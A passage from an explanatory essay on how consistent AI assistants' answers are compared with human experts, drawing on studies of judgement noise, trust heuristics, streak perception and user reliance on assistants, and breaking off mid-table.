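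Doctors' consistency also depends on the case. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2017) had 49 pathologists read a set of 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer but only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia, a borderline condition in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. In *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation*, Abujudeh, Boland and colleagues (2010) asked three experienced radiologists to reread scans. The radiologists had major disagreements with a colleague's earlier report in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

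In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term *occasion noise* for variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times. They think lasting differences between people, such as one judge being stricter than another, usually matter more. You can learn from a track record that a judge is strict, but not how occasion noise will affect that judge's next decision.

We can put these results on roughly the same scale as those for AI agents. Two tries at a task have the same result with probability (1 + C)/2, where C is the consistency after correction for the number of runs. This is about 75% for GPT-5.5 on GAIA, assuming five runs, 90% for the most accurate agent there, and 87% for GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks. The fingerprint examiners, at about 90%, are at the upper end of that range, while some of the pathologists' diagnoses fall above it and others below.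 It would still be wrong to rank people and machines on these numbers, because two different wrong answers from an agent count as agreement, while the experts had to repeat a particular verdict. The difficulty of the cases also has a large effect on both.

People and AI assistants are even harder to compare on long tasks. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007), in *Inconsistency of expert judgment-based estimates of software development effort*, asked seven experienced software professionals to estimate how much work 60 programming tasks would take. Six of the tasks came up twice over three months, and the two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. But the study tested only judgement about long tasks, and nobody did the work twice. A person who did would remember much of the first attempt and would probably go faster the second time. An agent in a new session usually starts again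 from nothing, so its earlier success is weaker evidence that it will succeed again than a colleague's would be.

### Are people drawing samples too?

Some psychologists think that human judgements vary for much the same reason as language models' answers. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess, either straight away or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. If the first guess had contained everything the person knew, a second guess could only have added error. Vul and Pashler concluded that people hold a range of possible answers in mind and that each guess is a sample from it.

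Averaging people's two guesses helped more when they made the second guess three weeks later than when they made it immediately, presumably because the first guess influenced an immediate second one. An assistant's earlier answer has a similar influence when a user repeats a question in the same chat. In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues argue that it can be sensible for people to decide from one or very few samples, because drawing more takes time they could spend on the next decision.

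The theory concerns uncertain judgements. It doesn't imply that someone who knows about the printed tax table will give $2,792 one month and $2,789 the next. So people are roughly consistent about well-known facts but often inconsistent on close calls. With an assistant, users may see the variation typical of close calls on questions that seem to be about well-known facts.

### Would removing the randomness help?

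One remedy is to make an assistant give the same answer every time. This would make a track record more useful in one narrow case. If a user has checked an answer and then sends exactly the same request to the same model, the check would still count. This would help with a monthly job whose input never changes.

However, it would not make the assistant right more often. The total variance depends only on average accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, removing variation between repeats adds an equal amount of variation between questions, and ρ rises to 1. An assistant that used to get every question wrong one time in five would now get a fifth of the questions wrong every time. The office worker could ask for her tax figure repeatedly and get $2,789 each time. She would also lose a useful warning, because if she had received two different figures, she would have known that at least one was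 wrong.

Wang found a similar trade-off when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from variation between repeated answers to the same question. At 0.2, most of it came from differences between questions, but the total noise stayed about the same.

Always returning the most common answer can also raise or lower an assistant's accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers half of its questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, for an average of 65%. Software that always returned its most common answer would get the first half right every time. If the assistant's wrong answers to each of the harder questions were all the same, the software would get those questions wrong every time, and average accuracy would fall to 50%. If the assistant instead answered the harder questions correctly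 60% of the time, average accuracy would rise from 75% to 100%. Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily return the most common answer, because it chooses one token at a time, but GPT-4's usual wrong start on the puzzle about the three girls suggests that it carries the same risk.

In *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, Chien and Danks (2025) argue on philosophical grounds against forcing systems to be deterministic. They define trust as making yourself vulnerable because you have good reason to expect the other party to act in line with your values. They argue that varied answers can help people explore alternatives, especially in creative work. They also argue that a fixed answer can look like the only correct one when several are reasonable, and users may then stop questioning it. The first argument has little force for a tax figure, which has one right value, but the second seems stronger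 there because an assistant that gives $2,789 every time appears reliable.

They also reject letting users set how much variation they will accept. A single control would treat all variation alike. In their example, a user who asks for a picture of a grilled cheese sandwich may not care which bread appears but will object to a kitten between two slices of grilled cheese. Separate controls for how the system interprets a request and how it chooses the content would solve that problem, but users would need to understand each one, and the settings could interact in unexpected ways. The need for so much adjustment might also make people trust the system less.

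Chien and Danks propose instead to judge variation by whether it affects what the user cares about. They present no experiment, and their proposal requires identifying the values of both the user and the system. They admit that people often can't state even their own values. The distinction is simple for the office worker, though, because the assistant can word its explanation differently every month as long as the number stays right.

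### When the model changes behind the name

Even a deterministic model would give repeatable answers only while the user kept getting that same model. Chien and Danks describe a sandwich-making robot that stops working at high temperatures. If its owner doesn't know about the limit, the robot seems to fail at random, although it follows a fixed rule. Users of a commercial assistant can be in the same position, because the company may change what runs behind the product's name or send different requests to different models.

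Some of this inconsistency is by design. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used software called a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based on the type and difficulty of the request. Smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. So two people could ask "GPT-5" the same question and get answers from different models.

It can also happen by accident. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic reported that on August 5 of that year a fault began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change to how the company balanced server load increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant,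 during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some users would have had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and neither group could have told from the product's name that their systems were configured differently.

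## Why do a few observations usually suffice to judge a person?

The office worker has seen her colleague get one tax question right. One success is weak evidence on its own, but people who know a tax rule rarely forget it within a month. She only needs the observation to find out whether her colleague knows the rule, so she can reasonably trust the colleague's next answer.

Psychologists have identified several rules of thumb that people use to judge one another from a few observations. Each works only if the people being judged have certain properties. The experiments behind these rules did not involve AI assistants, so applying them to assistants is an inference.

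### Children side with whoever was right before

Children use track records before they start school. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, showed children two speakers naming familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. When the speakers then gave conflicting names for unfamiliar objects, four-year-olds preferred the accurate speaker's names, while three-year-olds showed no preference. Both age groups preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted not knowing.

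In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues gave some speakers mixed records. Each speaker named four familiar objects, and one who was right 75% of the time might call a shoe a truck but get the other three right. The table shows how often children then accepted the more accurate speaker's word for a new object. Guessing would give 50%.

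| Accuracy of the two speakers | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% (second experiment) | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds seem to distrust anyone who makes a single mistake, so they can't choose between two speakers who have both made one. Four-year-olds seem to track either the number of errors or the proportion of right answers, but the experiments don't show which. This tracking didn't always show in their choices, since they had no preference when choosing whether to ask the speaker who was right 75% of the time or the one who was right 25% of the time. In an unpublished study that Pasquini and colleagues describe, children of both ages still favored the accurate speaker a week later.

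Four trials are enough here because luck plays almost no part in naming a ball. An adult who calls it a cookie is confused or joking, and is a poor person to ask about unfamiliar objects too. Luck matters much more with assistants. Suppose one assistant is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and a user tries each on four different questions. The worse assistant will have the better record 15% of the time, and the two will tie another 25%. The three-year-olds' rule of rejecting anyone who makes one error would do even worse. Even an assistant with 98% accuracy will probably make a mistake within 50 questions, so a user who followed the rule would eventually reject nearly every assistant.

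The children already knew what a ball was, so they could also tell whether the speakers' answers were right. Corriveau and colleagues point out that informants make many claims that nobody can check. People often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so the answers they count as successes may mostly be ones that only sounded right.

### When a success counts for more than a failure

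Adults don't give successes and failures equal weight. *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception* (Reeder and Brewer, 1979) argues that people think of ability as an upper limit on performance. A strong chess player may lose because of tiredness or lack of effort, but a beginner can't play like a grandmaster. One brilliant game is therefore good evidence of skill, while one bad game is weak evidence against it.

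Skowronski and Carlston (1987), in *Social Judgment and Social Memory*, found that people give more weight to successes than to failures when judging ability, but more weight to bad acts than to good ones when judging morality. One theft counts for more than several honest acts, because thieves also behave honestly much of the time. They propose that, in both cases, people give most weight to behavior that only one kind of person is likely to show.

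Some invented numbers show why this makes sense for ability. Suppose half the staff of a firm can do a certain tax calculation. Those who can do it get it right 70% of the time, because they are sometimes rushed. Those who can't do it get the right figure by luck 2% of the time. After one right answer, the probability that an employee has the skill rises from 50% to 97%. After one wrong answer, it falls to 23%. The success multiplies the odds that the employee has the skill by 35, while the failure divides them by only about 3.

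The rule depends on that 2%, because it works only if incompetent people rarely succeed by luck. Suppose an assistant answers the easier half of a user's questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A right answer triples the odds that the question is from the easier half, raising the probability from 50% to 75%. A wrong answer divides the odds by 7, lowering the probability to 12.5%. Someone who dismisses the wrong answer as an off day, as they would with a skilled colleague, gives more weight to the weaker evidence.

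Models often have occasional success on tasks they can't do reliably. The small model that Li and colleagues tested had mixed results on 78% of its business tasks. A success shows that the model can do the task. A person who can do a task will usually do it again if they try, but a model may fail on the next attempt because its answers are sampled.

If Skowronski and Carlston are right about the cause, the habit could change, because people who learned that assistants often succeed by luck would have a reason to give failures more weight.

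### One case is enough if the kind is uniform

The philosopher John Stuart Mill asked in 1843 why one instance is sometimes enough to justify a general conclusion, while in other cases a huge number is not. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, answer that the number of instances people need depends largely on how uniform they believe that kind of thing to be.

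They tested this on 46 students, who imagined exploring an unfamiliar island and finding a rare chemical element, "floridium", that burned with a green flame, and obese men from a local tribe. Some students read about one sample of floridium and one man, others about three or twenty of each. The students then estimated what percentage of all floridium would burn green and what percentage of the tribe's men would be obese.

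The students' most common estimate was that 100% of floridium would burn green, even when they had read about only one sample. Students who had read about 20 obese men still generalized less than those who had read about one sample of floridium. In explaining their estimates, 31 of the 46 students said for the flame that elements are uniform, and 31 said for obesity, in one way or another, that people vary.

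When a colleague answers one question about the tax table correctly, an office worker assumes that the colleague knows the table and will keep answering correctly, and she is probably right. An AI assistant answers some questions the same way nearly every time and others erratically, and she can't tell from one correct answer which kind she has asked.

People may also assume too much uniformity in things they know little about. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment by Quattrone and Jones (1980) in which Princeton and Rutgers students watched a film of one student making a choice, such as between rock and classical music. They then estimated how many of 100 others had made the same choice. Students generalized more from one person when they thought the film showed the other university. They knew how varied their own classmates were, but not how varied the other university's students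 were. Nisbett and colleagues found a difference of similar size at the University of Michigan, though with weaker statistical support. Most users rarely see an assistant answer the same question twice, so they may likewise assume its answers are more uniform than they are.

### When chance is out of sight

People reason better about luck when they can see its role. Nisbett and colleagues gave 157 students a story about David, who was choosing between a small college and an Ivy League university. His friends at the college liked it, while his friends at the university had many complaints. But on a one-day visit to each, David disliked the college and enjoyed the university. His friends had far more experience of the two places, yet 74% of the students advised him to choose the university.

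Other students read a version in which David listed the classes and activities at each place and chose which to visit by dropping a pencil on the list. Only 56% of them recommended the university. The share who mentioned that David had seen too little, or that the friends had seen more, rose from 35% to 56%. Choosing at random made David's visits better evidence, because they were more representative, but it mainly reminded the students that one day is only a sample.

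An assistant also produces its answer partly by random draws, but the user doesn't see them. If the same effect holds, showing users the randomness should make them more cautious. However, Swoopes and colleagues detected no significant effect on users' questionnaire answers when they showed ten replies instead of one, so showing the variation may not be enough.

Nisbett and colleagues also report Daniel Kahneman's suggestion that people expect a short meeting to give them a small but complete picture of someone, when it only gives them a sample of that person's behavior. A fluent conversation with an assistant could create the same expectation, though this is speculation.

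### How consistent do people think others are?

Kunda and Nisbett (1986), in *The Psychometrics of Everyday Life*, studied people's beliefs about consistency more directly. For example, if one person was friendlier than another on one occasion, how likely is the same person to be friendlier on the next? Such an estimate implies a correlation. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the correlation between occasions is r, the chance that the two people keep the same order is:

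1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.9 gives a chance of 86%, and one of 0.3 gives only 60%.

People estimated fairly accurately how consistent abilities are from one occasion to the next, but they greatly overestimated the consistency of social traits such as friendliness and honesty. They also underestimated how much more predictable an average over many occasions is than a single one. Kunda and Nisbett concluded that people judge consistency well when they know the data and can score it clearly. A spelling test, for example, has right and wrong answers, but somebody's friendliness at a party is harder to score.

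Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, followed 42 people over 3,512 occasions and found that single responses were rarely consistent, though averages were. They note that even Walter Mischel, a well-known critic of the idea that people behave consistently across situations, accepted that cognitive abilities are probably consistent. *Correspondence Bias*, by Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, reports that people infer lasting characteristics from behavior even when the situation caused it. Psychologists still disagree about how serious this mistake is, and a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, *The Person-Situation Debate*, describes the strongest claims about it as exaggerated.

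Answering questions looks like an ability, and people judge the consistency of abilities fairly well. But this kind of correlation shows whether the better of two people stays better, whereas ρ concerns whether one informant will get the same question right again. The distinction seldom matters with people, since someone who spells "rhythm" correctly today will nearly always do so tomorrow. It matters more with assistants, because one model can be reliably better than another on average even though both vary from try to try on the same question.

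Kunda and Nisbett's two conditions also suggest that users will be poor judges of how consistently an assistant answers the same question. Few people repeat a question often enough to learn how the answers vary. And much of what an assistant produces, such as advice or a summary, is hard to score, more like friendliness than spelling.

### Five out of five, or 47 out of 50?

People pay more attention to the proportion of successes than to the number of cases. Nisbett and colleagues recount a problem that Kahneman and Tversky set in 1972. One hospital has 15 births a day and another has 45, and people were asked which has more days when at least 60% of the babies are boys. Most said the two were equal, and the rest split about evenly between the hospitals. If boys and girls are equally likely, such days make up about 30% of the total at the small hospital and 12% at the large one.

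People have some sense that the number of cases matters. Nisbett and colleagues point out that it sounds reasonable to be puzzled that all nine of one's grandchildren are boys, but odd to be puzzled that all three are. People seem to neglect the number of cases mostly when a proportion catches their attention.

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) asked participants to judge which side a biased coin favored. Participants knew only that it landed on one side three times in five. With this coin, only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters, because each extra head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five heads and no tails give odds of 1.5⁵, or a probability of 88%, and so do 19 heads and 14 tails. Participants were much more confident after five heads out of five than after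 19 out of 33.

Ignoring the number of cases does little harm when one case nearly settles the matter, as with floridium or a colleague who either knows the rule or doesn't, but it can lead a user to choose the wrong assistant. Suppose one assistant has answered 5 of 5 varied questions correctly and another 47 of 50. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the first assistant's expected accuracy is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, and the second's is (47 + 1)/(50 + 2), or 92%. A user who compares only the raw scores, 100% and 94%, will pick the first assistant, which is probably worse.

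Small samples also lead people to give rare failures too little weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered people a choice between a certain gain of 3 and an 80% chance of gaining 4. Among people who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who learned the odds by pressing two buttons and watching the results. People in the second group typically pressed about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button. In seven tries, the gamble fails at most once 58% of the time, which makes the gamble look safer than it is.

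Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that psychologists came to think poorly of people's intuitions about probability partly because their experiments stopped giving participants a chance to learn. That is a fair reason not to conclude too much from the hospital problem. But rare failures remain hard to judge even for people who learn from experience, because a short run of experience often contains too few of them. How well people learn with actual assistants depends on the feedback they get.

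Overlooking rare failures is less dangerous with people because they often give some warning before they fail. A colleague may hesitate, look tired or say they have never handled such a case. An assistant can give the wrong figure of $2,789 as confidently as the right one.

### Are these rules good enough for people?

Someone who insisted on checking 50 answers before trusting a colleague would get little work done. The natural defense of the rules is therefore that they save time, and that human informants are predictable enough for a few observations to give most of the benefit of many.

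Nisbett and colleagues discuss a version of this defense, in which people knowingly use quick rules that work well enough instead of statistical principles. They doubt it, because people do reason statistically when a problem makes it easy. The story about David supports them. If students had decided that thinking about sample size wasn't worth the effort, a dropped pencil should not have changed their advice. But a rule can be efficient even if nobody chose it for that reason.

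A few observations might be enough to judge a person for several reasons. A colleague has an incentive to be right, since repeated mistakes would damage their reputation, and they remember what they said last time. They would also be ashamed to give a wrong figure, so they may check before answering or admit that they don't know. When they admit it, the listener doesn't have to discover their ignorance through errors, and even the three-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's experiments used such admissions.

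People are still not perfectly predictable. Ronfard and Lane (2016) note that human informants' reliability also tends to fluctuate, so listeners have to keep updating their assessments. The radiologists who often disagreed with their own earlier reports are an example. The rules work best for settled knowledge and worst for difficult judgements.

An assistant may have partial substitutes for these human motives. Its maker wants satisfied customers, and training can teach a model to check its work or say that it is unsure. These can raise its average accuracy, but they don't connect one answer to the next as a person's memory does. If the colleague had once answered $2,789 and then learned about the printed table, they would probably never repeat the mistake. If the office worker corrects an assistant in one chat, it may well give the right figure there. But unless it stores the correction,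 a new chat starts from the same probabilities as before.

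## Do people expect the next result to follow the last one?

People also pay attention to the order of an informant's results. After five right answers in a row, one user may expect a sixth because the assistant is doing well, while another may think a mistake is overdue. Psychologists call the belief that a run of results will continue the *hot hand*, after basketball fans' term for a player who has just scored several times. The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that a run of independent results is due to end, as when a roulette player bets on black because red has come up five times in a row.

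Many people expect some streaks to end and others to continue, but both expectations are wrong if results are independent and you know the odds. *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events* (Bradley, 2024) reports that lottery players avoid numbers that have won recently but buy more tickets from stores that have recently sold a winner. In coin-toss experiments, people have paid for useless tips from recent winners. Roulette players can make both mistakes in one game. They bet on red less often as a run of red gets longer, but they trust their next guess more when more of their recent guesses were right.

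### Does it matter who produced the streak?

One explanation is that people expect streaks from other people to continue and streaks from machines to end. This would make some sense, because a person, unlike a roulette wheel, can gain confidence, get tired or improve with practice. Caruso, Waytz and Epley (2010) argue more specifically in *The intentional mind and the hot hand* that streaks seem likely to continue when people perceive an intention behind them.

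Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, point out a problem with much of the evidence. Unlike the odds of a coin, a particular salesman's success rate is unknown, so a streak of sales is a good reason to raise one's estimate of it. They describe an experiment that tried to remove this difference by telling participants that a roulette wheel, a car salesman and a little sister shooting baskets all had the same past record of 50 out of 100. But participants didn't learn whether the rate would stay at 50%, and they read that the salesman and the sister were both trying to improve.

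There is also some evidence that people don't use a special rule to judge human performance. The Psychonomic Society's *Waking sleeping numbers with your hot hand* describes a study in which people judged sequences from human performance much as they judged sequences from chance.

### Bingo cages, analysts and share prices

In six online experiments with 1,351 people in total, Rao and Hastie separated the type of source from what people knew about its odds. Each participant watched 18 sequences of eight results, shown one at a time, and predicted the ninth result of each sequence. Six of the sequences ended in a streak of two to seven identical results. Participants read that the results came from one of three sources: a machine that drew red and blue balls from a bingo cage and put each ball back, an investment analyst whose portfolio rose or fell, or a company whose share price rose or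 fell.

In two of the experiments, participants learned nothing about how often each result occurred. In another two, they learned that each occurred exactly half the time. In the last two, the rate was 25%, 50% or 75%, with equal probability. One experiment in each pair asked for the probability that the streak would continue, and the other asked participants to choose the next result. The table shows the average probabilities.

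| What participants knew about the rate | Source | Streak of 2 | Streak of 5 | Streak of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bingo cage | 46% | 67% | 75% |
| Nothing | Analyst | 49% | 72% | 81% |
| Nothing | Share price | 48% | 79% | 84% |
| Always 50% | Bingo cage | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Always 50% | Analyst | 48% | 57% | 64% |
| Always 50% | Share price | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| 25%, 50% or 75% | Bingo cage | 45% | 71% | 76% |
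| 25%, 50% or 75% | Analyst | 51% | 82% | 86% |
| 25%, 50% or 75% | Share price | 52% | 72% | 77% |

When participants knew nothing about the rate, they expected longer streaks to continue whatever the source. Their forecasts were not reliably higher for the analyst than for the bingo cage, and were highest for the share price, which no single person controls. This is hard to explain if people expect streaks to continue because they see intention behind them.

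The source mattered more when the rate was always 50%. Averaged over all streak lengths, forecasts for the bingo cage were 11 percentage points lower than for the analyst and 13 points lower than for the share price. Participants who had to choose the next result showed the gambler's fallacy even more clearly. At every streak length, fewer than a third of them expected the bingo cage to repeat its last result. Rao and Hastie suspect that people accepted the cage's odds as fixed but thought of an analyst's 50% as an average of good and bad spells.

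In the experiments with three possible rates, participants' forecasts can be compared with a correct one. After a streak of seven, the rate is probably 75% but could be lower, so the correct forecast is 72%. Participants came close to this for the bingo cage and the share price, but overshot it by 14 points for the analyst. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people expect a streak to continue more when its source acts intentionally, but it is weak. The overall differences between the analyst and the other sources narrowly missed statistical significance, and they disappeared when participants chose a result instead of giving a probability.

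Rao and Hastie conclude that people mostly use streaks sensibly, to estimate a rate they don't know. The gambler's fallacy appears mainly when a mechanical device has known, fixed odds. Their participants read about sources and watched short sequences on a screen, so the results may not apply to someone who depends on a source for real work. The research they review also suggests that people expect a streak to continue by default. Very young children usually predict that it will, the gambler's fallacy first appears in elementary school, and adults predict repetition more often when they are short of time.

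### How one mistake can lead to the other

Economists have tried to derive both beliefs from a single error, the *law of small numbers*. The name plays on the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in a very long series of fair tosses will be close to one half. *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) describes people who exaggerate how closely a short series will resemble the long run.

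Someone prone to the gambler's fallacy thinks about a coin as if it were an urn with, say, five heads and five tails in it, and each toss removed one. After three heads, only two of the remaining seven would be heads, so the chance of a fourth would seem to be 29%. Real people come close to this. Using data from an experiment in which people made up sequences meant to look like coin tosses, Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, estimate that people follow three heads with a fourth only 30% of the time.

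This explains the gambler's fallacy, but the same error can also produce a belief in hot hands. In an example from Rabin and Vayanos, an investor watching a fund manager expects luck to even out, and so underestimates how often an average manager will have a long winning streak by luck alone. When such a streak happens, the investor concludes that the manager is unusually good and expects more wins.

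Suppose every manager really has a 50% chance of beating the market each year, but the investor thinks that one in ten is skilled and has a 75% chance. Rabin and Vayanos estimate how strongly people expect reversals, and Bradley describes a version of their model for yes-or-no results. Together these imply that the investor would put an average manager's chance of another win at 40% after one win, 33% after two and 28% after three. For a skilled manager, the figures would be 70%, 67% and 64%. The investor's beliefs then develop like this:

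| Wins in a row | Investor's probability that the manager is skilled | The same, for someone who knows that luck doesn't even out | Investor's forecast of another win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 44% |
| 2 | 23% | 20% | 41% |
| 3 | 37% | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 57% | 36% | 46% |
| 5 | 77% | 46% | 52% |
| 6 | 90% | 56% | 56% |

The chance of another win is always 50%, but the investor expects short streaks to end and long ones to continue. These forecasts stay fairly close to 50% because the two errors partly cancel out, but nothing corrects the investor's opinion of the manager, who has no skill. After six lucky wins, the investor is 90% sure that the manager is skilled.

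In the full model, managers also come and go. The investor takes a streak as a sign that better managers have joined the fund, and tends to overestimate how much the fund's ability has changed and underestimate how long the change will last. Rabin and Vayanos suggest this could help explain why people pay for actively managed funds that do worse than passive ones.

Bradley tested the model on 201 people who knew they were watching a fair coin. They saw 14 tosses and then either bet on the next one or estimated how often it would be heads. When betting, they acted on the gambler's fallacy. When estimating frequencies, the same people leaned towards the hot hand, as if the earlier tosses had made them doubt that the coin was fair. The model can't fully explain why the type of question matters so much. Rao and Hastie similarly found that participants who had to choose a result predicted repetition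 less often than those who gave a probability. So users might say that an assistant has become more reliable and still act as if it were due for a mistake.

### Is the hot hand an illusion?

For decades, psychologists cited basketball as the standard example of people seeing patterns in chance. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky reported an experiment in which 26 college players took up to 100 shots each, from a distance where they would make about half. On average, they made 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was a cognitive illusion.

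Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in this comparison. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times, writes down every toss that comes straight after a head, and works out the proportion of heads among the tosses written down. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Tosses written down | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
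| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average of the six proportions is 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. This happens because HHH supplies two heads but has the same weight in the average as a sequence that supplies a single tail. Pooling the eight recorded tosses removes the problem, because four of them are heads.

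The same thing happens in longer sequences, and the effect is larger for flips that follow several heads in a row. A player who makes exactly half of 100 shots, with no hot or cold spells, should on average appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The college players shot 3 points better on average. After a correction for each player's shooting percentage and number of shots, that difference rose to 13 points, which was statistically significant, and 19 of the 25 players with usable data shot better after hits. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season shot 12 points better than the median one.

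Miller and Sanjurjo conclude that the hot hand is real in basketball. That removes the standard example of the fallacy, but they accept that fans may still believe in hot hands too strongly. Data from real games are less clear. Scientific American quotes an analysis by the computer scientist Pelechrinis, which found that after three successful shots in a row, Stephen Curry's success rate was 7.5 percentage points below what the quality of his shots would predict. This may be partly because defenders pay more attention to a player who has just scored, which is one reason Miller and Sanjurjo prefer controlled experiments. Evidence of a hot hand in basketball is no reason to expect a winning streak at roulette to continue.

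The same statistical bias could mislead a careful user of an AI assistant. Suppose a user asks three unrelated questions a day, and the assistant has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If the user calculates each day's success rate on questions that came straight after a right answer, then averages these rates over many days, the result will be about 73%. The same method gives about 84% for questions that came straight after a wrong answer. The assistant would seem to do better after a mistake, even though its chance of being right never changed. Miller and Sanjurjo (2016) suggest, in an earlier draft of *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?*, that the gambler's fallacy can survive experience in this way, because people who remember short episodes and give each one equal weight will keep finding evidence for it.

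### What would people expect of an assistant?

An assistant resembles both the analyst and the bingo cage. It writes like someone trying to answer, but it draws its words at random. The user usually doesn't know its success rate. The experiments above did not involve AI assistants, so the claims below are predictions.

If intention is what matters, users should expect a sixth right answer after five in a row, whatever they ask next. This explanation doesn't clearly predict what they will expect after a single wrong answer, since one mistake is not a streak.

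The other explanations give numerical forecasts. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time on average. Someone who knows this, but expects luck to even out as strongly as Rabin and Vayanos estimate, will be less confident after five successes and more confident after a failure. Someone who is unsure of the average will do the opposite. In the table, this second user starts as if they had already seen eight right answers out of ten. The last two rows give the correct forecasts for a user who knows the average, and the bottom row uses a repeat correlation of 0.5 with the U-shaped curve that Wang fitted to models' results.

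| Forecast that the next answer will be right | After five right answers | After one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| User who expects luck to even out | 69% | 96% |
| User who is estimating an unknown average | 87% | 73% |
| Correct forecast, unrelated questions | 80% | 80% |
| Correct forecast, same question in new chats | 97% | 40% |

The gambler's fallacy is most dangerous after a wrong answer. A user who thinks another mistake is less likely because the assistant has just made one, and asks the same question again, will be 96% confident in an answer that has a 40% chance of being right. A user who estimates an unknown average is being much more reasonable, but still misses the difference between the bottom two rows. This user would be too pessimistic about a question the assistant has just answered correctly five times, and much too optimistic about one it has just got wrong.

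The experiments with three possible rates suggest that people could learn to do better. The bingo machine picked one of three cages at random and drew all eight balls from it, which is like choosing one question and asking it in eight new chats. Participants who knew this made good forecasts. Rao and Hastie did not test a machine that picked a new cage before every ball, which would be like asking eight unrelated questions. The correct forecast would then be 50% after any streak. Neither their experiments nor Bradley's separate luck within a question from differences between questions, so they can't show whether users would make this distinction without help.

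Assistants can also have real streaks. A user who asks several similar questions in a row may get a run of right answers because all of them are easy. Within one chat, an early mistake can lead to others, and Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 must have given some users a run of wrong answers. A user who suspects that an assistant is performing worse than usual may therefore be right, but a few wrong answers are weak evidence. An assistant that is right 80% of the time will get two unrelated questions in a row wrong once in 25 tries.

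To test this directly, researchers could tell participants an assistant's average accuracy and show them five right answers. One group would see five answers to the same question, each from a new chat, and the other would see answers to five unrelated questions. With the numbers above, the first group should forecast a 97% chance that the next answer is right, and the second group should forecast 80%. Researchers should also ask participants to bet on the next answer, because Bradley's results suggest that their bets may not match their forecasts.

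## Do people learn how far to trust an assistant by watching it?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments in which an assistant was right every time, half the time or never. People who learned the correct answer after each question came to rely more on the accurate assistants, but the others relied on all of them about equally.

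### Four right answers, or four wrong ones

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers after each conversation.

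The adviser was usually an AI model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched.

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% switched if the assistant had been right all four times, 80% if it had been right twice, and 61% if it had been wrong every time. In Experiment 2, 128 other students got no feedback, and about 90% switched regardless of the assistant's record.

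These two experiments left room for doubt because they took place at different times and the last question was always one the participant felt very unsure about. To address both problems, the researchers in Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. On that question, the assistant therefore always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the assistant had a perfect record, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

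The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on the last question in all four experiments.

| Experiment | Last question | Adviser right 4 of 4 | Right 2 of 4 | Right 0 of 4 |
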